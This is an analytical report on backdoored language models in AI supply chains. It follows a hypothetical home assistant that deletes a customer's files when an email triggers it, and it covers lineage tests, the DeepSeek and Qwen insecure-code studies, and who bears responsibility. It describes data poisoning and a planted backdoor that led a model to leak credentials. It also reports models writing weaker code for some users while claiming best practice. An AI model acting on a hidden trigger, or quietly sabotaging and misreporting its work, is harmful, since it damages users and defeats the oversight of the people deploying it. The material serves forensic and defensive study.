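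Removing the files CodeTracer flagged cut the attack success rate, which had ranged from 17% to 89%, to 3% or less. This is good evidence that the flagged files included the cause, but not that any particular file contributed, because CodeTracer flags files that resemble the harm and doesn't measure their effect on the model.

CodeTracer makes several assumptions that might not hold in the home-assistant case:

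- **The data is available.** The hobbyist may have deleted the dataset, or trained on an altered copy.
- **The base model is clean.** If the backdoor came from the base model, CodeTracer could still flag innocent files that happen to resemble the harm.
- **The report of harm is honest.** Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports, since an attacker could invent one.

The household dataset also contains conversations rather than code, and Gao and colleagues leave assistants that act through tools to future work. Similar steps might find replies that delete files, but they would probably miss poison that looks nothing like the harm it causes. Bouaziz and colleagues showed that such poison is possible.

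### Finding a model's ancestors

An investigator can't test the earlier versions of a model without knowing which models they were. Lineage tests try to answer this using the models themselves, which is useful when the documentation is missing or wrong. They compare different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Access to the suspect model | Also needed | Shows who descends from whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
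| Answers to selected questions | Queries only | The possible ancestor and an unrelated model | No |
| Next words on many prompts | Queries only | A list of possible ancestors | No |
| Weights | Weights | A possible ancestor with the same dimensions, and some unrelated models | No |
| Order of training examples | Queries, preferably with probabilities | The ancestor's training data in its original order | Yes |
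| Improvement on fine-tuning tasks | Probabilities | Every model in the family, and examples of every task | Yes |

### Comparing outputs

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) borrows an idea from scholars who work out how old manuscripts are related by looking for shared variants. An unusual mistake shared by two models is better evidence that they are related than a shared correct answer, which each may have learned independently.

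The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the possible ancestor gets wrong. For each one, the ancestor must confidently choose the same wrong answer whatever order the options are in, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. The method then counts how often the suspect model gives the same answers as the ancestor. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately developed Qwen model matched it on 10.

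The full test covered 56 public models and 770 pairs. The method found 87.8% of the related pairs when the threshold was set so that 1% of unrelated pairs matched by mistake. That error rate is a problem in a large search, because comparing a model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false matches.

A match also doesn't show that one model inherited another's weights, because Zhang and colleagues count distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's outputs, as relatives. They did not test models altered to avoid detection, and they say their method should not be the only basis for attribution.

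Many lineage tests compare one pair of models at a time, which doesn't suit a product with several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, instead produce a set of likely ancestors. One version of their method works as follows:

1. It gives the suspect and every candidate up to 100,000 unfinished sentences and records how often each candidate's next word differs from the suspect's.
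2. It checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. To do this, it repeatedly shuffles the results among the candidates and sees how often an equally close match appears.
3. If such matches are rare, it moves that candidate into the set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

If *α* is the error rate the investigator will accept, the method aims to guarantee:

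P(the set contains every true ancestor among the candidates) ≥ 1 − α

The researchers collected 455 models from Hugging Face, each with up to 3 billion weights. When they set *α* at 5% and included two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent, so this test doesn't show how well the method would tell apart models that had been merged together.

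The guarantee limits how often a true ancestor is missed, but not how often an unrelated model ends up in the set, although the set's small average size suggests that this was uncommon. The guarantee also holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large, and it doesn't apply if the true ancestor isn't on the list of candidates.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a developer accused of copying could also use the test as a defence if no candidate stands out. But the test might find no connection because the developer used a model that wasn't on the list, or changed a copied one enough to hide the resemblance.

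Comparing outputs has a more basic weakness. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

### Comparing weights

The German company has its product's weights, so it can compare them with those of other public models. A fine-tuned model's weights usually differ only slightly from its parent's. But anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange the neurons within a layer. The model works exactly as before, yet a simple comparison with its parent's weights shows little in common.

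Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying together the weights that lead into and out of each block of the model. The product stays the same when someone reorders the neurons. All trained models of this type share part of the pattern in these products, so the researchers subtract it:

signature = (outgoing weights × incoming weights) − (average diagonal entry × identity matrix)

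The identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the similarity between the two models' signatures, averaged over their blocks. It is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. The investigator sets the threshold by measuring how high unrelated models score.

In experiments on small language models, descendants made by fine-tuning, compression or merging in an adapter scored at least 0.855, while independent and distilled models scored no more than 0.004. The test can therefore distinguish a model that inherited another's weights from one that learned to imitate its outputs. Zhang and colleagues' method is not designed to make this distinction.

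The researchers also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of the same size and design. Two close descendants scored above 0.99. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, and the seven independent models all scored below 0.001. When the researchers rearranged the neurons in several public models, their score hardly changed, but a simple comparison of weights lost more than 93% of its signal.

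The score does not show which of two models came first, and it is also high for two models that share an ancestor. This matters for merges because people usually merge models that share a base. The company could confirm which family its product belongs to and still find that hundreds of fine-tunes from that family look related to it. The score tends to fall with each generation, so it might help to rank them. But as Thakur and Khoury stress, a score alone does not prove where a model came from or that anyone did something wrong.

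### Using the order of training examples

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test has a much firmer statistical basis. Language models memorise examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of this order survive fine-tuning. Developers normally shuffle their data at random before training, so a model with no connection to that training run should not show better recall of examples that came late in the shuffle.

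The developer of the possible ancestor takes a sample of its training examples and measures the probability that the suspect model gives to each one. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so the developer corrects for this using an independent model. The last step is to calculate:

test result = rank correlation between (corrected probability of each example) and (its position in training)

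Because the order was random, the developer can calculate exactly how likely a given correlation would be if the suspect were unrelated. The calculation doesn't depend on what the data contains or how similar the two models seem. A positive result also indicates that the suspect was derived from the developer's model and not the reverse, since only a model made after that training run could carry traces of its order.

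The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become convincing over enough text. The researchers tested 41 fine-tunes of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had about a one in 100 million chance or less of producing a result that strong. Three models with much weaker results had also become considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, so whatever hid their origin had made them less useful.

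The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a well-known research model. According to the documentation, the developers removed duplicate texts from the training data. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found very strong evidence that the developers trained the model on the version with duplicates.

The main obstacle is getting the data in its original order. Many developers won't publish it, for commercial reasons or because they fear copyright claims. They can still run the test themselves, or publish the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. In the home-assistant case, the base-model company could use the test to show whether the product descends from its model. The hobbyist's fine-tuning dataset may be too small for the test to give a clear answer.

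### Recovering a directed family tree

An investigator who knows that two models are related still needs to know which came first, because a parent can pass a backdoor to its child but not the other way round. An earlier method, MoTHer (2025), works out which model is the parent from the models' weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that the models give to text.

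Fine-tuning a model on a task makes it give higher probabilities to that task's examples, and its descendants tend to keep some of this gain. For every ordered pair of models, the researchers measure how much the second improves on the first at each task. If the first is the second's parent, there should be a large gain on exactly one task and little change on the others. The score is therefore:

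parent score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

Suppose that someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, which improves its mathematics score by 0.5, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, which improves that score by 0.3. Comparing the final model with each possible parent gives:

- The mathematics model scores 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.
- The base model scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, because two tasks have improved since then.

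The method correctly chooses the mathematics model as the parent. Treating the translation model as the parent instead gives 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested a method for identifying a model's parent on 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they used the fine-tuning examples, and 56% when they used similar examples that the models had not seen. Naming the base model as every model's parent was right 32% of the time. Comparing the models' weights was better for finding which models were directly connected. It missed no connections in any tree, but it didn't show which model in each pair was the parent.

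The method assumes that the investigator has every model in the family and knows all the fine-tuning tasks. It also excludes merged models, because they have more than one parent. It could help with the hobbyist's model and its ancestors, but not with the step that produced the German company's package.

### Descent and responsibility for the backdoor

Even a perfect family tree would not show which ancestor carried the backdoor. The home assistant descends from the first company's base model, but so might thousands of harmless models. The investigator still has to give the email to each ancestor and see how the model responds. An ancestor that deletes files very likely carried the backdoor. If an ancestor does nothing, the backdoor might have entered later, or that ancestor might have carried it in a dormant form.

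The investigator also needs the exact file that the next person used. An uploader can replace a poisoned model with a clean one under the same name, and a lineage test would probably still show that the replacement is closely related to the product.

A model can also be the source of a backdoor in another model that inherited none of its weights, because it can write poisoned training examples for that model. A test that compares weights would not find this connection. In Adhikesaven and colleagues' study, links through training data far outnumbered links through inherited weights.

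Tracing the behaviour to a particular example in the household dataset would be a considerable success, but it wouldn't show who wrote the example or whether they meant to cause harm. Investigators would need evidence from outside the model and its training data to establish either.

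## Can it be tied to a culprit and shown to be deliberate?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a backdoor in a model's weights and released it outside research, so there is no example of investigators tracing one to a culprit. The closest cases are two attacks on ordinary software, SolarWinds and XZ Utils, and a dispute over whether Chinese developers deliberately made their models write insecure code for certain users.

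### Confirmed incidents

The confirmed supply-chain attacks involving AI all used malicious code. Attackers put it either in model files, such as those uploaded to Hugging Face, or in software such as LiteLLM, which had over 95 million downloads a month when they tampered with it in March 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, describes two malicious LiteLLM releases that stole credentials and then kept contacting a remote server for further instructions.

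Investigators linked the theft to a group called TeamPCP because they recognized its methods. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the attackers used a maintainer's hijacked account and followed the same pattern as in attacks on two security companies' tools earlier that month. One of those tools, a scanner called Trivy, was probably their way into LiteLLM. The name TeamPCP links these attacks but does not identify a person.

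The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, although nobody has reported that the attackers altered a model. A listing as an AI incident therefore doesn't show that a model's weights were backdoored. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported in July 2026 that no solid evidence had ever established that Chinese models contain the hidden backdoors US officials fear.

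The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because victims might not recognise one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to plant a backdoor in a Qwen model. When the backdoor was triggered while the model was running inside a coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials. A company whose credentials were stolen this way might blame a leaked password and never examine the model.

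### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds, an American company, makes network-management software called Orion. From March 2020, about 18,000 customers installed an Orion update that contained a backdoor. The attackers used it to break further into nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

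On SolarWinds' systems, investigators found the program that had inserted the backdoor while Orion was being built, and signs of a harmless trial run in autumn 2019. They could also examine the outside servers that the backdoor contacted. Another security company, Volexity, connected the attackers to earlier break-ins at an American think tank. The attackers' choice of victims also suggested spying, since they ignored most of the 18,000 and pursued government departments and technology companies.

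In January 2021, US agencies said the attack was likely Russian in origin. In April, the US government attributed it with "high confidence" to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and Britain said it was "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible. Russia denied responsibility. The governments did not publish all their evidence, and they presumably had secret sources. Outsiders could see that a skilled espionage group was responsible, but they largely had to trust the governments about which one.

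XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. An account called Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the overworked volunteer who ran the project to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could let an attacker control some computers over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

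The backdoor was clearly deliberate, because it accepted commands only from someone with a particular secret key. But the culprit's identity is still unknown. Jia Tan could be one person or a team, and no government has publicly attributed the attack. Most of the account's changes carried the time zone used in China, while a few carried Eastern European ones. Some researchers think the culprit worked in Eastern Europe and occasionally forgot to fake the time zone, but a careful attacker could have planted the Eastern European ones to mislead investigators. The attack's ultimate targets are also unclear.

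### What weights reveal about their author

An investigator with a backdoored model would have less to work with:

| Evidence | In the software cases | For a set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Jia Tan left over two years of messages and code changes | An upload page, plus login records that the sharing site may keep |
| Infrastructure | The SolarWinds backdoor contacted servers | Often nothing, unless the backdoor sends data to a fixed address; a cloud company may have billing records for the training |
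| Style | Investigators could compare the code with older malware | The wording of poisoned examples, if anyone still has them, and any scripts published with the model |
| Timing | Jia Tan's changes carried times and time zones | Upload times, plus training logs that the culprit probably controls |

Most evidence of who created a backdoor and whether it was deliberate is outside the weights. The weights are billions of numbers produced by training, so they have no programming style for an investigator to recognise. Two backdoored models might share an unusual trigger or method, which would suggest a common author, but anyone can copy a published method.

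In the home-assistant case, the account that uploaded the merged model may have existed for a week and posted nothing else. The sharing site might have a record of the internet address the account used, but that address could belong to a service that hides its customers' locations. If investigators find a person behind the account, they still have to rule out that someone else had taken it over, as happened with LiteLLM. The base-model company is easier to identify, but the culprit there could be an employee or an intruder rather than the company.

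### DeepSeek and the question of intent

The developer of DeepSeek-R1 is known, and the dispute is about intent. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether the model wrote less secure code for groups that the Chinese government dislikes. Tom's Hardware reported that Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about this "largely without evidence".

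CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek's model on 50 programming tasks, each paired with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a bank in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers sent each combination five times, making 30,250 prompts. They ran the downloadable model directly, so any effect came from its weights rather than from filters in DeepSeek's app. Another language model graded the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

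Without any description, 19% of the answers had security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although the exact figure is 43%:

relative increase = (27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 0.43

Industrial control systems seem to account for part of that increase. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Washington Post's earlier report on CrowdStrike's research, which found flaws in 22.8% of answers for industrial control systems when the prompt named no region or group. If both figures come from the same tests, with 250 prompts each, adding Tibet raised the number of flawed answers from 57 to 68, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce.

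Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst results, because the company did not give comparable rates for other prompts about Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, so the broader finding doesn't depend on the one headline figure. But without those rates, readers can't tell how large the typical effect was.

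The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program before it refused. CrowdStrike concluded that training had built the refusals into the weights, possibly because Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That would make the refusals at least partly deliberate. But a developer could train a model to refuse certain requests without intending the code it does write to be insecure.

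Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, and other experts gave the Washington Post three possible explanations for the insecure code:

- DeepSeek could have sabotaged it under government orders.
- The model's training data could contain worse code from regions such as Tibet, or code that somebody had tampered with.
- The model could have learned to treat certain groups as bad and produce bad code for them, without anyone telling it to.

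FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, favours a more suspicious reading, and there are some grounds for it. DeepSeek has legal duties to the Chinese state, and the affected groups include some that the state represses. In one example, the model's insecure payment code came with a claim that it followed best practice, which is what a saboteur would want users to believe.

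CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. On this account, political training might have given the names of these groups negative associations that also affected the code. The research CrowdStrike cites found roughly the reverse, that training models to write insecure code made them hostile on other subjects, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

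Two details fit an unintended effect better than sabotage. The insecure payment code wasn't valid, so a programmer would soon have noticed a problem. And the highest rate of flaws the Post reported, 42.1%, was for the Islamic State, which has a terrible reputation almost everywhere. A model that had absorbed negative associations might well write worse code for such a group, but a saboteur working for Beijing would have little reason to concentrate on it.

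Someone could test the explanation by training two otherwise identical models, one with the political material and one without, and comparing the code they write. Only DeepSeek is likely to have the data needed to do this for DeepSeek-R1. Even if the political training did cause the insecure code, investigators would need internal messages, instructions or witnesses to show whether anyone had expected it.

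### Later tests of Chinese models

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, ran a similar test on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* compares the flaws in code written for a US federal agency with those in code written for nobody in particular:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
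| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The researchers made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. An even split across the five models and 27 descriptions of the user would give seven or eight scored runs per combination, though the researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times. The large figure for Qwen deserves attention, but the 5% for DeepSeek could easily be noise.

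The quality of Claude's code also depended on the customer, improving when the customer was a US agency. Nobody takes this as evidence that Anthropic sabotages everyone else, so such a difference doesn't by itself show intent. Booz Allen's researchers suggest that a government customer led Claude to aim for a higher standard, while some Chinese models got caught up in long reasoning about Chinese policy and then wrote worse code.

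Booz Allen acknowledges in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that it has no proof the flaws are intentional. One of its researchers compared them to weak mortar in a castle wall rather than a secret gate. The company still recommends banning the models from government work and critical infrastructure. It sells cybersecurity services to the US government, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject but does not make its measurements wrong.

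Fox News asked two outside researchers about the report. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that real users would rarely mention working for the FBI, and that the published evidence did not support Booz Allen's causal claims or a verdict on Chinese models in general. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers on purpose. He suspected that they were a side effect of political training and that the effect was small in practice. In answer to Olejnik's point about prompts, he said a coding agent might read the name of a government agency in its working files even if the user never mentions it.

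Booz Allen had used the Chinese models online instead of downloading them, so some of the effect could come from the online services rather than the weights. Heim said models accessed this way may be more prone to bias. The four Chinese companies did not respond to Fox News.

A third test, from the AI security company Hirundo, appeared in October. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that 70% of the applications Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defence contractor had vulnerabilities, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, describes the gap as a 19% higher risk. The gap disappeared after changes to the model's parameters. This is useful to anyone running the model, but it does not show how the gap arose, because such changes could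 remove either planted or accidental behaviour.

These tests make it more credible that some Chinese models write worse code for some American customers, but they do little to show that anybody planned it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a related problem in studying refusals. Comparing Chinese and American models cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because the models also differ in their training data, design and other choices.

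The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated several Chinese models. Its duties include assessing them for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, but its headline findings mostly concern ability and censorship. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the leading ones, and CAISI found another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese. Neither finding is evidence for or against a hidden backdoor.

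After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China jointly reported in November 2026 that the security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This finding is a good reason for better testing, but the possibility of an undetected problem is not evidence that somebody caused one.

### Evidence planted to blame someone else

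Attackers sometimes leave false clues. In 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the malware matched tools used by North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this part did not fit the rest and concluded that someone had forged it. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

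Public components and poor records make it easier for someone who plants a backdoor in a model to frame another contributor. They could put poisoned examples in a dataset that an innocent person is known to use, or upload a backdoored model under a name that resembles someone else's. Technical tracing might then correctly identify the component but still direct suspicion at the wrong person.

The value of a clue depends on how much more likely it would be if the suspect were guilty:

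strength of a clue = P(clue, if the suspect did it) ÷ P(clue, if someone else did it)

Suppose that the poisoned examples contain phrases typical of the household dataset's author. Assume a 50% chance of finding these phrases if the author wrote the examples, and a 0.1% chance if somebody else did and was not trying to imitate the author. The clue then makes the author's guilt 500 times as likely relative to the alternative. But if there is a 5% chance that another culprit would deliberately copy the style, the strength falls to about 10:

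0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 10

Clues such as language, time zones and account names are easy to fake, so they deserve little weight on their own. Records from before the attack that the culprit could not alter, such as a cloud company's bill for the training run, are stronger evidence.

A tool's country of origin is particularly weak evidence of where the attacker is from. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with a Chinese-made tool that used a DeepSeek model. Anyone in the world can download an open tool, so the attacker may not be Chinese.

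### Investigating across borders

The home-assistant case involves people and companies in several countries, and the sharing site and the cloud service may be in others. Investigators might need records from all of them, but companies often delete login records after a few months.

Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, can ask one another to quickly preserve computer data while they prepare a formal request for it. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has also let authorities in one member country directly order many online service providers in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. These rules help if the provider cooperates and still has the records. Russia and China have not joined the Budapest Convention, and an attacker can choose services in countries that rarely answer requests.

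Intermediaries can hide a culprit's identity even when the services are in friendly countries. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes Chinese developers who copied the abilities of American models by sending them requests through resellers and other third parties that concealed the users' details. Somebody uploading a poisoned model could hide in much the same way, though this case did not involve backdoors.

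Finding a suspect may not lead to a trial. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so the officers charged over the Olympics attack are safe from an American court while they stay in Russia. An accused government can also deny everything and refuse to let anyone question the suspect.

The accuser may have interests too. The September advisory said that the Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Two months later, in their foreword to the House report, the chairmen made the stronger claim that Beijing itself was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". After CrowdStrike's study, Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thought the technical findings did not entirely justify the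 remark.

Companies also have reasons to play down the danger. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Jensen Huang as saying that excellent open-source models should be used. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. These interests don't show who is right, but an investigator should give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check.

### How much proof is enough

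A full attribution has to get three things right: the component, the culprit and the intent. Doubts about each of them add up:

P(all three) = P(component) × P(culprit, given the component) × P(intent, given both)

If an investigator is 90% sure at each of the three steps, the probability that all three are right is about 73% (0.9³). Whether that is enough depends on how the finding will be used.

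An intelligence agency can work with such a figure. In standard US intelligence terms, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% or more. Analysts separately state their confidence, which reflects the quality of their sources. They can use secret evidence and revise the judgement later. A government might reasonably act on a "likely" judgement by warning companies or watching a suspect more closely, but its public statements should keep the word "likely".

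A criminal conviction needs much more. In many countries, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a 73% chance falls well short of that. They must also tie a particular person to the act, generally with evidence that the defence can challenge. Under the Budapest Convention, the offence of damaging or deleting someone's data must be intentional, so a hobbyist who unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset would not be guilty of it. On the public evidence, prosecutors would have no defendant for the XZ Utils backdoor and could not prove intent if they accused DeepSeek of sabotaging its code.

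A buyer choosing a model doesn't need to prove who did what. The choice is about future risk, so even a small chance of a serious problem can be enough to reject a supplier:

reject the cheaper model if (extra chance of serious harm × cost of that harm) > money saved

For example, if a cheaper model would save a company €60,000 but add a 1% chance of a €10 million loss, the expected loss is €100,000, so the company should choose another model. The calculation is the same whether the harm would come from sabotage or a side effect of training. The company still needs some evidence for the 1%, and it should compare the model with realistic alternatives, which also have flaws.

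CrowdStrike advises testing a model thoroughly in the setting where it will be used, because general benchmarks could miss problems like the ones it found. The German company could follow this advice by testing the assistant with its own tools and typical customer emails. If the results were bad, the company could reject the model without publicly accusing the developer. A rule based only on the developer's country would help it less, since the backdoor might have come from the dataset's author, the hobbyist or whoever made the merge.

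## Who ought to answer when many parties contributed?

Whether or not anyone identifies the culprit, other people behind the assistant might owe the French customer an explanation or compensation for her lost photographs, depending on what they did and what they ought to have done. The law has rules about who pays, but the moral question comes first because people judge those rules partly by whether they seem fair.

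### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where many officials shape each decision. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole. He preferred to judge each person separately, by whether they helped cause the outcome, by acting or failing to act, and whether they did so willingly rather than in ignorance or under compulsion.

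Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that usually no single party controls the whole chain, and that each party may see only one or two steps along it. They call this limit the accountability horizon. The German company can see no further than an account name, and the hobbyist probably doesn't know that the company exists.

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, had already applied the problem of many hands to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while denying liability for it. She noted that the most obvious cause of an accident is often not where people made the important decisions. In the home-assistant case, the obvious cause is an email, but its sender may not have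 made any of those decisions.

Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They argue that machine learning makes the problem worse, because developers build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many hands. The maker of a general model also can't foresee every use. If the model fails in a particular product, the maker may have described its limits badly, or the integrator may have ignored them. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge. That seems optimistic for backdoors, since the culprit has a reason to hide the evidence. *No One to Blame* (2026), by contrast, includes supply chains that cross organisations among the conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for harm from AI.

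Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners, seven of them open-source contributors, for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Many acknowledged that AI systems could do harm but thought dealing with it was someone else's job. Even those close to the finished product tended to place responsibility elsewhere. One, who had built a public demonstration of machine translation, said final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels.

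This was a small study, and it was not about backdoors. It shows what developers believe about their duties, which doesn't settle what those duties are. But it suggests how several people could pass along a poisoned component, each assuming someone else had checked it.

### Blame and the duty to repair

Someone who plants a backdoor deserves blame because they did it deliberately. Someone who fails to check for one deserves blame only if they could reasonably have checked and had some duty to. But a person can have a duty to repair harm without being to blame for it. If you borrow a neighbour's ladder and a thief steals it from your locked shed, you probably still owe your neighbour a replacement, even though you did nothing wrong.

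The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, meaning who has to pay. Cooper and colleagues separate the two by saying that an accountable party answers for something blameworthy, while a liable party compensates the victim. The German company could therefore pay the customer without having done anything wrong, or pay her and still owe her an explanation of what happened.

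Money is only one kind of remedy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm (recourse), restoring what the victim had (repair), compensating the victim (reparation) and preventing the next case. Different parties can provide these remedies to the customer. The German company can switch the assistant off, but restoring her photographs requires a backup. Anyone with money can compensate her. Preventing a repeat may depend on the sharing site, which can take down the package.

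Hopkins and colleagues argue that victims get a remedy only if it is achievable and the necessary parties agree to it or somebody compels them. In their invented example, a company updates a hospital's speech-to-text model, which then makes mistakes transcribing doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patients' records and worsen the predictions of another company's model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The two companies may not know of each other, so the maker of the sepsis model could lose customers without learning why. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly blame another.

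### Blaming only the planter

One view is that whoever planted the backdoor is the only wrongdoer. Everyone else in the home-assistant case was deceived, including the German company, and it seems unfair to punish people for trusting a deliberately disguised component. Blaming them might also help attackers, because a saboteur could try to ruin a competitor by poisoning a dataset it used, and the public would blame the competitor for the harm.

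*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the planter's guilt differs in kind. Hilbert, who has been an expert witness in lawsuits over social media and AI, grades responsibility by how specific a person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm. He compares a language model to a die with a vast number of sides. Its developer chose the odds but not the result of any particular roll. To extend his comparison, someone who plants a backdoor has sold a die that looks fair but lands on a chosen face on command, so their intention is as specific as it could be.

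But one person can be fully to blame without clearing everyone else. A burglar is fully to blame for a burglary, and a security guard who left the door open is still to blame for doing so. Treating the planter as the only wrongdoer also leaves the customer without compensation if the planter is known only by a pseudonym, and it gives the German company no reason to be more careful next time.

### Holding the company that chose the parts responsible

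The German company selected the package, connected it to customers' email and files, and charged for the result. It is also the only party the customer has dealt with. She had no way to choose a different dataset or inspect a merge, but the company could have refused a component from an account that nobody could identify.

Writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares AI companies that deny responsibility for subcontracted work with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for sweatshop conditions because a subcontractor had made its shoes. Nike could send inspectors to a factory, but the German company can't inspect a training run that a stranger finished last year. That difference excuses the company for not knowing what happened in the training run, but it is also a reason not to rely on the resulting model.

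Cooper and colleagues go further and favour strict liability for the parties best placed to prevent harm, who would have to pay even if they were not at fault. They argue that this would encourage those parties to take great care and move the "bad luck" away from victims.

Cobbe and colleagues see a danger in giving downstream companies duties they can't fulfil. If a rule makes a company vouch for training it had no part in, the company has an incentive to pretend it can, and the people who did the training escape responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI services that customers use over the internet without seeing the model. The German company has the weights, so it can do more than those customers, but it still can't reconstruct how a stranger made them.

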